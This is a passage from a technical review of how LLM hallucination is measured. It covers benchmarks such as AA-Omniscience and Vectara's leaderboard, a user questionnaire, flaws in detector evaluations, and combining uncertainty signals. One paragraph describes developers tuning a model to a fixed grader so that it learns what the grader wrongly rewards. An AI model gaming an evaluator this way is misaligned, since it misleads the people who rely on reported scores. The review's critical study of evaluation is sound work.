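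Under this definition, a model's hallucination rate can rise when it learns more. If the same model learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it now has 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 declined. It makes as many errors as before and is more useful, but its hallucination rate doubles to 50%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%. Its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which together with its net score implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

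Fable 5.1 therefore answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is much better at declining questions it can't answer correctly. On these figures, Fable 5.1 would score higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half the credit for a right one.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score. With so few wrong answers, it can only be behind them because it gets fewer than half of the questions right. In an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis page, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can't store many facts, so it probably achieved this by declining to answer nearly every question it couldn't get right.

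Artificial Analysis also includes the results in its Intelligence Index, a broader ranking of model ability, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would score 5 of the 15 available points, while one that answered everything and got 40% right would score 4.

### Gemini 3 Pro on both rankings

Gemini 3 Pro's ranking depends heavily on the benchmark. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it took first place on the new Artificial Analysis index in late 2025, but its 13.6% hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard put it outside the top 25.

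Both results can be right, because the two tests reward different behaviour. AA-Omniscience rewards a model for recalling facts without a source, while Vectara's test supplies a source and tells the model to use nothing else. If a passage mentions a treaty without its date and the model adds the correct year, the summary becomes more informative, but HHEM should give it a lower score. Models that know more can add more of these facts, which could help explain why so many reasoning models did badly on Vectara's leaderboard, although Vectara didn't test this idea in its launch post.

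The Decoder also reports in its headline that hallucination rates remained high, so Gemini 3 Pro probably led the index because it knew more answers, not because it declined more of the questions it couldn't answer. The Decoder notes that MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index, which measures general ability, but poorly on AA-Omniscience, while the much older Llama-3.1-405B did well on AA-Omniscience. On Vectara's leaderboard, gpt-oss-120b also had a hallucination rate above 10%, so Vectara's ranking and AA-Omniscience sometimes agree.

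### Asking users instead

Neither benchmark measures what people make of the answers. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, propose a short questionnaire for this, modelled on the System Usability Scale, which product designers have used since 1996. After a session with a model, the user rates ten statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statements form five pairs, one for each dimension, and each pair has a positive and a negative statement. If *p* is the rating of the positive statement and *n* that of the negative one:

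dimension score = (*p* − *n*) / 4

The overall score is the mean of the five dimension scores, so it ranges from −1 to +1. The ratings below are invented, and the statements are shortened.

| Dimension | Positive statement | *p* | Negative statement | *n* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The response was reliable | +1 | It often contained false information | −1 | 0.50 |
| Source reliability | Sources were easy to verify | −1 | Sources were missing or invented | +1 | −0.50 |
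| Logical coherence | The reasoning was sound | +1 | The reasoning had unfounded steps | −1 | 0.50 |
| Deceptiveness | False information was easy to recognise | +1 | False information sounded confident | +1 | 0.00 |
| Responsiveness to guidance | I could get more accurate answers | +2 | The model ignored my instructions | −1 | 0.75 |
| **Overall** | | | | | **0.25** |

Müller and colleagues' guidelines classify an average of 0.25 as moderate perceived reliability. They recommend reporting the five dimensions as well, because the average alone does not show problems such as this user's complaint about sources.

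They also compute a consistency check for each pair, (*p* + *n*)/4, and treat values beyond 0.25 in either direction as a possible sign of confusion or mixed feelings. In the example, the deceptiveness pair has a value of 0.50, but the user hasn't contradicted themselves, because a false statement can be confident and still easy to recognise. Deceptiveness had the lowest share of consistent pairs in Müller and colleagues' study, 61%. They conclude that users find this judgement the hardest, but the low share may be partly because the two statements aren't true opposites. The positive statement is also hard to rate for someone who noticed no false information.

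### What the study of 193 people showed

Müller and colleagues recruited 193 adults who had never worked in AI development. Each used two of five public chatbots for 15 minutes and filled in the questionnaire after each session, giving 386 evaluations. Student experimenters helped the participants write two kinds of prompts. Some were about things the participants already knew or could easily check, such as the area of Austria. Others were traps, such as a request to describe the career of an invented chemist and quote his critics.

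The mean score was 0.24. Factual accuracy scored highest, at 0.34, while source reliability scored 0.18 and deceptiveness 0.09. In 23% of the evaluations, the user agreed that the model frequently produced false information, and in 44%, that it presented false information in a confident and misleading way. Users in this study were thus more troubled by how the model presented errors than by how often it made them. Because the prompts were designed to provoke errors, these figures don't estimate how people rate chatbots in ordinary use.

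The scale worked well as a questionnaire. It took about four minutes to complete, and its internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.87. Alpha approaches 1 when people who answer one item favourably also answer the others favourably. The items therefore measure something in common, but that could be a general liking for the chatbot. Müller and colleagues also point out that prompts designed to provoke errors spread the scores out, which tends to raise alpha.

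The most important missing evidence, as they acknowledge, is a comparison of the scores with an objective count of hallucinations in the same conversations. They propose a study of at least 200 recorded sessions in which experts would check each factual claim. They predict a correlation of at least 0.40 between the questionnaire score and the share of claims that are true, and say that the scale should be renamed or restructured if the correlation is below 0.20. They haven't yet tested whether people give similar ratings on another day, whether the scale works the same way across languages and groups of users, or whether the same five dimensions appear in a new sample.

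There is good reason to doubt that the correlation will be high in ordinary use, because users can't report errors they don't notice. A model that is convincingly wrong will therefore get a good score. Participants in the study chose some topics they knew well and set traps whose answers they knew to be false, whereas people more often ask a chatbot about things they don't know.

### What one number hides

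A single rate also averages over different kinds of requests. Vectara found higher hallucination rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally on longer articles too. Suppose a model hallucinates on 2% of simple articles and 12% of complex ones. On an even mix of the two, its overall rate would be about 7%, which is too low for a company that summarises only technical manuals and too high for one that summarises only simple news. The rate also doesn't reflect severity, since a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong dose.

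The choice of grader affects the score too. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade part of its Intelligence Index. Scores rose slightly even though the tested models hadn't changed, and rankings stayed largely the same. Vectara's other leaderboard uses FaithJudge, a judge from Tamber and colleagues that is given labelled examples. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.9% for GPT-4o. These rates can't be compared directly with those from HHEM, because the two leaderboards also use different texts and tasks.

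Developers can tune their models to a fixed grader. A developer could generate many summaries of its own articles, score them with HHEM and train the model on those with the highest scores. Some of the improvement would be real, but the model would also learn whatever HHEM wrongly rewards. Keeping the test articles private doesn't prevent this. Tuning was easier when the leaderboard used the downloadable version of HHEM, but developers can still pay to use the commercial one.

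Developers also have a motive to tune a model to its grader. Intel used a testimonial from Vectara to advertise the leaderboard result of its Neural-Chat-7B model. That isn't evidence of tuning, though, and neither Vectara's launch post nor Artificial Analysis' benchmark page reports a case of it.

Artificial Analysis checked for a related problem, training on the test questions, by comparing scores on the questions it publishes with scores on those it keeps private. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is no sign that developers trained widely on the public questions. This check can't detect tuning to the grader, because a model tuned that way would gain equally on both sets. To detect it, someone would have to grade the same answers with an independent evaluator, or have people check them, and look for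 models whose advantage disappears.

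## The case that published detector results are inflated

A detector, like a model on a leaderboard, may score highly because it suits the test. Measuring a detector requires answers labelled good or hallucinated, and human labelling is slow and expensive. Many test sets therefore use false answers that a language model wrote on request, or labels from a program that compares each answer with a reference. Both shortcuts can create patterns that separate good answers from bad ones for reasons unrelated to truth. A detector that relies on these patterns does well on the test but badly in use. Sceptics think this accounts for much of the progress that papers report.

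### A word count that looks like a detector

Suppose a test set contains four questions, each with a good answer and a false one that a model wrote on request.

| Question | Good answer | Words | Hallucinated answer | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which river flows through Vienna? | The Danube | 2 | The river that flows through Vienna is the Rhine | 9 |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | 2 | The author of *Middlemarch* is Jane Austen | 7 |
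| What is the symbol for tin? | Sn | 1 | The symbol for tin is Ti | 6 |
| When did the Berlin Wall fall? | It fell in 1989 | 4 | In late 1987 | 3 |

A program that treats longer answers as riskier ranks 15 of the 16 possible pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.94, without checking any facts. Its AUROC drops to 0.06 if the correct and false answers exchange phrasings, so that the correct ones become "The river that flows through Vienna is the Danube" and so on, and the false ones become "The Rhine", "Jane Austen", "Ti" and "It fell in 1987". A detector that checked the facts would do equally well on both versions.

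Some real test sets are nearly as easy. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examines 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, in which hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words and the median faithful answer has 25, so a rule that accepts every answer under 28 words would accept at least half of the faithful answers and none of the hallucinated ones.

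### PARALLAX and the answer in the prompt

*PARALLAX*, by Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu of Virginia Tech, looks for such shortcuts in tests of internal-state probes. A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text) to estimate whether an answer is hallucinated.

In four of the six test sets, the prompt contains both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. The activations then partly encode the wording of those answers, and a probe can learn how the false ones tend to sound. To measure how much the wording gives away, *PARALLAX* uses a control called TxtEmb, which never sees the activations. It turns each answer into a list of word weights, which are higher for words that are frequent in that answer and rare elsewhere, and compares two lists by cosine similarity:

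control score = cos(weights of hallucinated answer, weights of reference answer)

The result is 1 if the answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. When a probe's AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's, *PARALLAX* attributes the probe's result to wording. The table shows AUROC for the control and three of the 22 detectors, with Llama-3.3-70B as the model.

| Test set | Answers in prompt | Control | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
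|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | Yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Legal (court cases) | Yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (common myths) | Yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| HaluBench (mixed questions) | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth (answers from sources) | No | – | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

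DRIFT, the paper's own probe, compares activations between four upper layers. SAPLMA, from 2023, uses activations from a single layer at the last word. SelfCheckGPT compares the answer with ten other sampled answers.

The best evidence comes from a second run of DRIFT on HaluEval, in which the model wrote its own answers instead of seeing the supplied ones. DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The paper's headline figure for the inflation is larger, at up to 0.43 points, but no before-and-after comparison in its tables matches it.

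The control is crude. It uses the reference answer, which no detector has in real use. The formula as printed gives one number per pair of answers, so it can't by itself tell which of the two is false. A high control score shows that a detector could infer the labels from wording, but not that a particular detector did. Fifteen of the 22 methods scored below 0.60 on HaluEval even with the answers in the prompt, so the leak didn't inflate their results.

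### What survives the control

*PARALLAX* covers twelve open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but it tests all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. It tests four methods on the other eleven models, using two of the test sets.

SAPLMA and DRIFT hold up consistently. Across the twelve models, each averages an AUROC of 0.88 on HaluBench, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. Their lead on TruthfulQA is small. With Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT scores only 0.04 above the control there, so by the paper's own rule that result should be attributed to wording.

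Scores on HaluBench may be inflated too. In one figure in *PARALLAX*, the control scores about 0.50 on the sets without answers in the prompt, but in the main results it scores 0.77 on HaluBench. A method that the paper describes as needing the answer in the prompt still scores 0.97 there. The two probes beat the control by 0.14, however, so they probably detect something besides word choice.

The paper also describes RAGTruth as an unsolved benchmark, with every method scoring between 0.43 and 0.57. But its own table lists one method at 0.39 and another at 0.78, the latter being a probe that measures how much the activations vary over ten sampled answers.

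The RAGTruth test was also an unusual one for probes. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) lists the six models whose answers people labelled for RAGTruth, all older models such as GPT-4 and Llama-2. Llama-3.3-70B must therefore have either been given other models' answers or generated new ones that the human labels don't describe. The probes also had only 400 training examples.

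*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports much better results on RAGTruth, using the activations of a model that only reads the answers. Its probe has an AUROC of 0.859 when averaged over the tasks and 0.894 when all the answers are pooled. The pooled figure is higher because hallucinations are more common in some tasks than others, so a detector gains by recognising the task. For example, about 69% of RAGTruth's business descriptions contain a hallucination, compared with 43% of all its answers. If the three tasks were equally common, a program that flagged every business description and nothing else would have an AUROC of just under 0.7.

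### Word overlap as a label

When a model answers in its own words, somebody still has to decide which answers are right. Many studies leave this to ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap that researchers designed for summaries. It finds the longest run of words, not necessarily adjacent, that the answer and the reference share in the same order:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

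A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its word-overlap score against the reference is below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and is labeled a hallucination. If the reference is "12 May 1945", the wrong answer "12 May 1944" scores 4/6, or 0.67, and is labeled correct. When the reference is one word, any answer of six or more words is labeled a hallucination, even if it is true.

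The cut-off varies between studies too. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists well-known detector papers that use 0.3 and others that use 0.5. The answer "That would be Paris" scores 0.40, so it is labelled correct at 0.3 but hallucinated at 0.5. Valjakka and colleagues found that the cut-offs that best matched human labels on 900 answers were between 0.03 and 0.07.

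These errors don't affect all detectors equally. If a detector gives long answers a high risk and the labelling rule also fails long answers, the two will agree because of length, whether or not the answers are correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that a shared bias like this shifts AUROC systematically instead of just adding noise, and can favour some methods over others.

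Janiak and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *The Illusion of Progress*. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three public datasets, scored the answers with six detectors, and labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. The table shows AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, where AUROC fell most when the judge's labels replaced the ROUGE-L labels.

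| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| EigenScore | Variation in activations across samples | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | Complexity of the activations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across samples | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Janiak and colleagues report that perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, but they divided the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives 31%. Either way, perplexity looked like a good detector but turns out to be only slightly better than guessing.

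The changes for Llama are smaller. Averaged over the three datasets, switching from word-overlap labels to the judge's labels raised perplexity's score from 0.715 to 0.725 and semantic entropy's from 0.751 to 0.760, but lowered EigenScore's from 0.763 to 0.686. Word-overlap labels distort the ranking of detectors but don't always inflate their scores.

Janiak and colleagues had three people check 200 of Mistral's answers to find out which labels were better. The judge's labels had a precision of 0.74, compared with 0.40 for ROUGE-L's, and both had a recall of 0.96. The sample was balanced across cases in which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

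### How far length alone goes

Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. With ROUGE-L labels, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

Length remained useful under the judge's labels. The table compares three length measures with three detectors by their average AUROC across the datasets. In this test, the models saw five example answers before each question.

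| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of lengths across samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Semantic entropy beats the best length measure by only about 0.02 on each model. EigenScore does no better than a word count, perhaps because it mostly measures length. Its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

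Longer answers are more likely to contain an error, so length is partly a legitimate signal. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a formula based only on length had an AUROC of 0.843. Adding three other inputs, including the model's confidence, raised it only to 0.858. But on narrow questions with short answers, length did slightly worse than guessing, at 0.449. A company whose answers are all about the same length would gain little from a detector that mostly measures length, even if its published score is high.

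### Errors that the annotators missed

Human labels can also be wrong. RAGTruth is the main human-labelled test set for source checkers, and its annotators seem to have missed many hallucinations. The company Blue Guardrails published a relabelled part of it as RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*), and the number of marked spans in 408 answers rose from 86 to 865.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the detector results on these labels in *RT4CHART*. Their own detector, also called RT4CHART, splits an answer into claims and has GPT-4o mini check each one, first against overlapping chunks of the source and then against the whole source. They also relabelled all 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test set and named the result RAGTruth-Enhance.

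| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth++ recall | Enhance precision | Enhance recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| Vectara's source checker | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.894 | 0.608 |
| MetaQA | 0.941 | 0.216 | 0.853 | 0.102 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 | 0.143 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.781 | 0.920 |

On RAGTruth++, the four existing detectors are nearly always right when they flag an answer, but they catch at most 27% of the hallucinated answers. In Vectara's own tests on RAGTruth summaries with the original labels, its commercial checker had a recall of at least 75.8%.

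Labels that miss hallucinations can overstate a detector's recall and understate its precision. Suppose annotators mark 20 of 100 answers as hallucinated, and a detector flags 20 answers, 15 of them correctly. Its precision and recall are both 0.75. Reviewers then find errors in 50 more answers, including four that had counted as false alarms. The detector's flags haven't changed, but 19 of the 20 are now correct, so precision rises to 0.95. Recall falls to 19/70, or 0.27, because there are now 70 hallucinated answers to find.

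The new verdict depends on whether the added labels are right. For RAGTruth-Enhance, a language model picked out 1,546 answers on which it disagreed with the original labels, and two members of the team reviewed them. In 676 of these, the reviewers found a hallucination where the original annotators had marked none. Some of the answers contain plain mistakes. For example, one source reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew, but the answer says 100 passengers and five crew. Other cases are less clear. Yu and colleagues class 39% of the added spans as unsupported generalisations and 18% as inferences stated as fact, and careful readers could disagree about many of these, depending on how strict they are.

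Relabelling can also overcount errors. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth with newly labelled answers from three more models, and a check of those labels found mostly false alarms and few missed errors. Yu and colleagues also developed the detector that did best on their own labels, although it did best on Blue Guardrails' labels too.

A score with low recall at one threshold may still be useful. Vectara's checker raised no false alarms on RAGTruth++ at a threshold of 0.5, so a user could raise the threshold and catch more errors. Yu and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show how well the scores rank the answers. LettuceDetect's low recall has a different explanation. Kovács and Recski trained it on RAGTruth's original labels, so it learned to accept the kinds of error that the first annotators missed.

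### Replies to the sceptics

Developers can remove most of these shortcuts, and some already do. *CHORD* (2026) uses HaluEval but leaves the hallucinated answer out of the prompt and has the detector score what the model itself writes. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for several kinds of detector, also has the model under test generate its own answers. Reporting a word count beside every detector takes no real effort, and averaging results by task prevents a detector from raising its score by recognising the task. These fixes are not yet standard. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, listed the properties a good benchmark should have and found no existing benchmark with all of them.

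Automatic grading can also be much better than word overlap. Valjakka and colleagues compared seven judges with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who labelled the same 300 answers had a kappa of 0.81. When the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.02 to 0.31, depending on which model wrote the answers. When the prompt asked whether the answer was factually correct, its kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.78.

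The small change in the prompt matters because a trivia reference is often a single name, so a judge that checks whether the reference supports the whole answer will fail one that gives the right name and adds a true detail. The better prompt says that a detail missing from the reference is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or is false. Claude Opus 4.7 did well with both prompts, scoring 0.69 or above, but a strong judge may or may not interpret an ambiguous instruction sensibly. Janiak and colleagues' judge labels are more trustworthy than word overlap, but you can only know how good a particular judge's labels are by comparing a sample of them with human labels.

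### Which detectors the criticism reaches

The evidence is strongest against internal-state probes. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can learn any difference between them, including one unrelated to hallucination, and *PARALLAX* found a probe that did this. But the finding supports a narrower conclusion than the paper suggests. SAPLMA scored near chance on the leaky HaluEval set and well on HaluBench, whereas a probe that relied on leaked answers would show the opposite pattern.

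*PARALLAX* didn't test source checkers, and its criticisms may not apply to them in the same way. A checker like Vectara's receives one source and one answer, never the two competing answers together. If it was trained on other data, it also can't have learned the writing patterns of the model that produced HaluEval's false answers. Those answers could still be easier to detect than real errors if they happen to be longer or odder, so Zhang and Wang's results for HHEM on HaluEval may be too favourable. The relabelled RAGTruth, which concerns missed errors, is a more serious challenge for source checkers. Someone who uses such a checker at its default threshold can trust most of its flags but shouldn't assume that an unflagged answer is sound.

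For sampling methods, the main problem is how studies grade the answers. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli labelled questions by word overlap in the multiple-testing experiments described earlier, so some of their high AUROC values may come from the labels. The direct evidence suggests that published scores need a moderate correction. In Janiak and colleagues' tests, with the judge's labels and no example answers, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.76 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, well above chance. SelfCheckGPT's poor results in *PARALLAX* are weaker evidence against using agreement between samples in general, because SelfCheckGPT is only one such method and *PARALLAX* did not test semantic entropy computed directly from the samples.

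## Whether combined scores beat the best single signal

Better labels change each detector's measured performance, but they don't settle whether to combine detectors. In a CVS Health study, Chauhan and colleagues recommend a fitted combination as the default when graded answers are available. They argue that the graded answers needed to find the best single signal are already enough to fit a combination. Doubters reply that the gain is small or comes from extra computation. *PARALLAX* reports that combining signals usually worsened results and recommends a single probe.

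### Two detectors that fail together

A second signal helps only if it gets different answers wrong than the first does. Suppose a test set has 100 hallucinated and 100 good answers, and every detector either flags an answer or passes it. Each detector flags 70 of the hallucinated answers and 30 of the good ones, for an AUROC of 0.70. The combined score is the number of flags an answer gets from a pair of detectors.

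In an independent pair, each detector flags 70% of the 100 hallucinated answers regardless of which ones the other flags, so both flag 49 and both miss 9. In the correlated pair, the two detectors give the same result on 90% of the answers.

| | Hallucinated: two flags / one / none | Good: two flags / one / none | AUROC of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated pair | 65 / 10 / 25 | 25 / 10 / 65 | 0.72 |
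| Independent pair | 49 / 42 / 9 | 9 / 42 / 49 | 0.78 |

Combining the detectors' scores raises AUROC by 0.08 for the independent pair and 0.02 for the correlated pair, although all the detectors are equally good on their own. No weighting can detect the 25 hallucinated answers that both correlated detectors miss.

Adding a poor detector can also make the combined score worse. If the second detector flags half of all answers at random, the sum has an AUROC of 0.65, lower than the first detector alone. Fitting can shrink a useless signal's weight towards zero, but the weight has to be estimated from a limited number of graded answers.

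Real signals overlap a lot. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compares estimators on 12 pairings of dataset and model. The seven with the highest average AUROC fall into three clusters whose members rank answers in similar orders. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for models that work with images. Most white-box signals, which need access to the model's inner workings, correlate strongly with one another. The black-box signals also correlate with one another, but the two groups correlate little with each other.

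According to *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), hallucinations have several causes, which is a reason to expect such differences. Comparing samples with each other can reveal that a model lacks a fact, and so can comparing its answer with a source text.

### How the robustness study worked

Chauhan and colleagues tested combinations of signals on four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Five of their nine datasets have 1,000 short-answer questions each, two on maths, two on general facts and one on reading comprehension. Two more contain 1,052 programming problems in total, which the researchers treat as one dataset in their main results. The last two ask for a paragraph about a river or an edible mushroom, which the researchers score claim by claim. With the programming problems counted as one dataset, there are 32 pairings of model and dataset.

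For each question, the model wrote one answer and ten more samples. The study computed 19 signals for each short answer: six from token probabilities, seven from agreement between samples, four that mix the two, and two in which the model assesses its own answer. It trained each combination on 70% of a dataset, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this for 25 random splits.

Two of the four methods for combining signals are the weighted average and the logistic regression described earlier. The other two build decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions about the signals. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

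Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the short answers against references and the claims against Wikipedia, while the programming answers had to pass test cases. Because Gemini might grade its own answers too generously, two people from the team graded 400 short answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o without seeing Gemini's grades. They agreed with each other on 97.5% of the answers and with Gemini on 98.8% and 96.2%, and agreement was about the same for both models' answers. The labels are therefore much better than the word-overlap labels in many earlier studies, at least for short answers. The human check didn't cover the claims from the river and mushroom paragraphs.

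### How large the gain is

In the study, the best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings. A lead of half a point and one of seven points both count as one win, so the table below adds the average gain, calculated from the study's results for each method. Those results are rounded to two decimals, which turns one of the 30 wins into a tie.

| Way of combining | Ahead | Tied | Behind | Average gain in points |
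|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four in each setting | 29 | 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Random forest | 24 | 5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Logistic regression | 25 | 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Weighted average | 24 | 6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Gradient boosting | 19 | 6 | 7 | 1.0 |

A gain of two points means that, out of 100 random pairs of one hallucinated and one good answer, the combined score puts two more in the right order. The largest gains are about seven points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on maths. On programming problems, the gain is one or two points for every model.

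As in the 2025 experiments, the comparison favours the single signals, because Chauhan and colleagues picked the best one using the test answers. But they describe no rule for choosing among the four combinations before seeing the test results, so they seem to have picked the best combination with hindsight too. The results for each method show that a user who had chosen logistic regression in advance would still have beaten the best single signal in 25 settings and lost in two, both maths sets with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is good evidence that combining signals brings a real but usually small gain.

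Combining signals helps more if the alternative is to use the same signal for everything. Entailment probability, which measures how strongly the samples and the original answer entail each other, was the best all-round signal on short answers, with an average AUROC of 0.75 over 20 settings. Combining the signals with logistic regression, fitted separately to each dataset, raised the average to 0.81. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's own estimate that its answer is true scored 0.86 on both maths sets but only 0.64 on SimpleQA, where entailment probability scored 0.82.

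Some of the signals counted as single are already combinations. CoCoA multiplies an answer's token probability by its similarity to the samples, with no fitting, and it was the best single signal in three of the 20 short-answer settings. The fitted combinations would have a slightly larger lead if they were compared only with signals that are not themselves combinations.

The study's margins of error are probably too narrow. All 25 splits reuse the same 1,000 questions, so the margins reflect variation between splits but not variation from the choice of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 93% of the HotpotQA questions right, which leaves about 21 wrong answers in each test portion, so a one-point lead on that dataset is very weak evidence that one method is better.

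### How many graded answers it takes

On the 1,000-question sets, the smallest training sample had 100 graded answers. The weighted average stopped improving at 100 to 200 graded answers, and logistic regression at 200 to 300 in most settings. The tree methods needed 300 to 500. On the river paragraphs, gradient boosting sometimes got worse with more training data, a sign that it was fitting noise.

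An earlier study, *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), also found gains from 100 graded answers. The best combinations improved on the best single method by up to 0.06 on average in prediction rejection ratio, which measures how quickly errors disappear as a system withholds its least confident answers. Adding up raw scores didn't work, because one signal may run from 0 to 1 and another from −40 to 0, so the signal with the wider range dominates the total. Even a plain average improved considerably once the signals were on a common scale.

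At a 7% error rate, 100 graded answers include only about seven hallucinations, which is very little data with which to learn weights for 19 signals. For a fairly accurate model, the number of graded errors therefore matters as well as the number of graded answers.

### What the extra answers pay for

The study also fitted combinations to restricted sets of signals, which helps separate the effect of combining signals from the effect of computing more. The AUROC figures below are averages over the 20 short-answer settings, calculated from the study's results.

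| Signals allowed | Extra answers per question | Best single signal | Best combination | Wins for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 11 of 20 |
| Text only, mostly agreement | 10 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| All signals | 10 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 18 of 20 |

When no extra answers are generated, combining signals adds 0.7 points on average, and two settings on the same maths dataset account for about two thirds of that gain. The six token-probability signals all summarise the same list of numbers, so they behave like the correlated pair in the example above. Without extra answers, a single token-probability signal therefore works almost as well as the combination.

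In average AUROC, the text-only combination is three points below the full one and only equals the best single signal from the full set. Chauhan and colleagues call text-only combinations nearly as effective as full ones because they win 19 times out of 20, but those wins are over the best text-only signal.

The value of the ten samples depends heavily on the model. For the two GPT models, the best token-probability combination averages 0.77 and the best text-only combination 0.78, so the ten extra answers add almost no improvement over signals that cost nothing. For the two Gemini models, the gap is larger, with averages of 0.69 and 0.80. Users can check whether sampling helps with their model by testing it on one graded batch before paying for samples on every request.

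Combining all the signals for a short answer takes ten samples, up to 55 comparisons between texts to group them by meaning, and the self-assessment calls. For a long answer, the study's method takes ten samples, 21 calls to another model to split and merge the claims, and a comparison of every distinct claim with every sample. *OpenHalDet* likewise found that methods based on repeated generation consistently take more computation than methods that reuse a single answer, and it recommends reporting computation alongside accuracy. This is an objection to combining signals only if a system would have to start sampling to do it. A system that already samples ten answers to compute one agreement signal can compute the other six with little extra computation.

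On HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the text-only combination scored 0.857, but the combination of all signals scored only 0.822. Adding signals can lower the score when there are few errors to learn from, and each training portion here had about 49 errors. The single-signal figures are also inconsistent. The study reports 0.828 for the best text-only signal and 0.818 for the best signal of any kind, but the second figure should be at least as high as the first because the full set should include every text-only signal. The figures may come from different runs. If 0.828 is right, the full combination scores below the best single signal in this setting, and the number of settings where it beats the best single signal falls from 30 to 29.

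### Fitting on one dataset and testing on its companion

Most of the datasets come in pairs from the same field, such as two maths sets, so Chauhan and colleagues could fit a combination on one and test how well it ranked answers to the questions in the other. These combinations beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 tests, tied in two and lost in three. In 13 tests they did as well as a combination fitted on the target dataset itself, and they were never more than three points worse.

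The study again identified the best single signal from the test answers and chose the combination method separately for each condition. The combination's three losses were by one or two points. Two were in settings it had also failed to win when the dataset stayed the same. The third was on programming problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the combination scored 0.79 and the best single signal scored 0.81.

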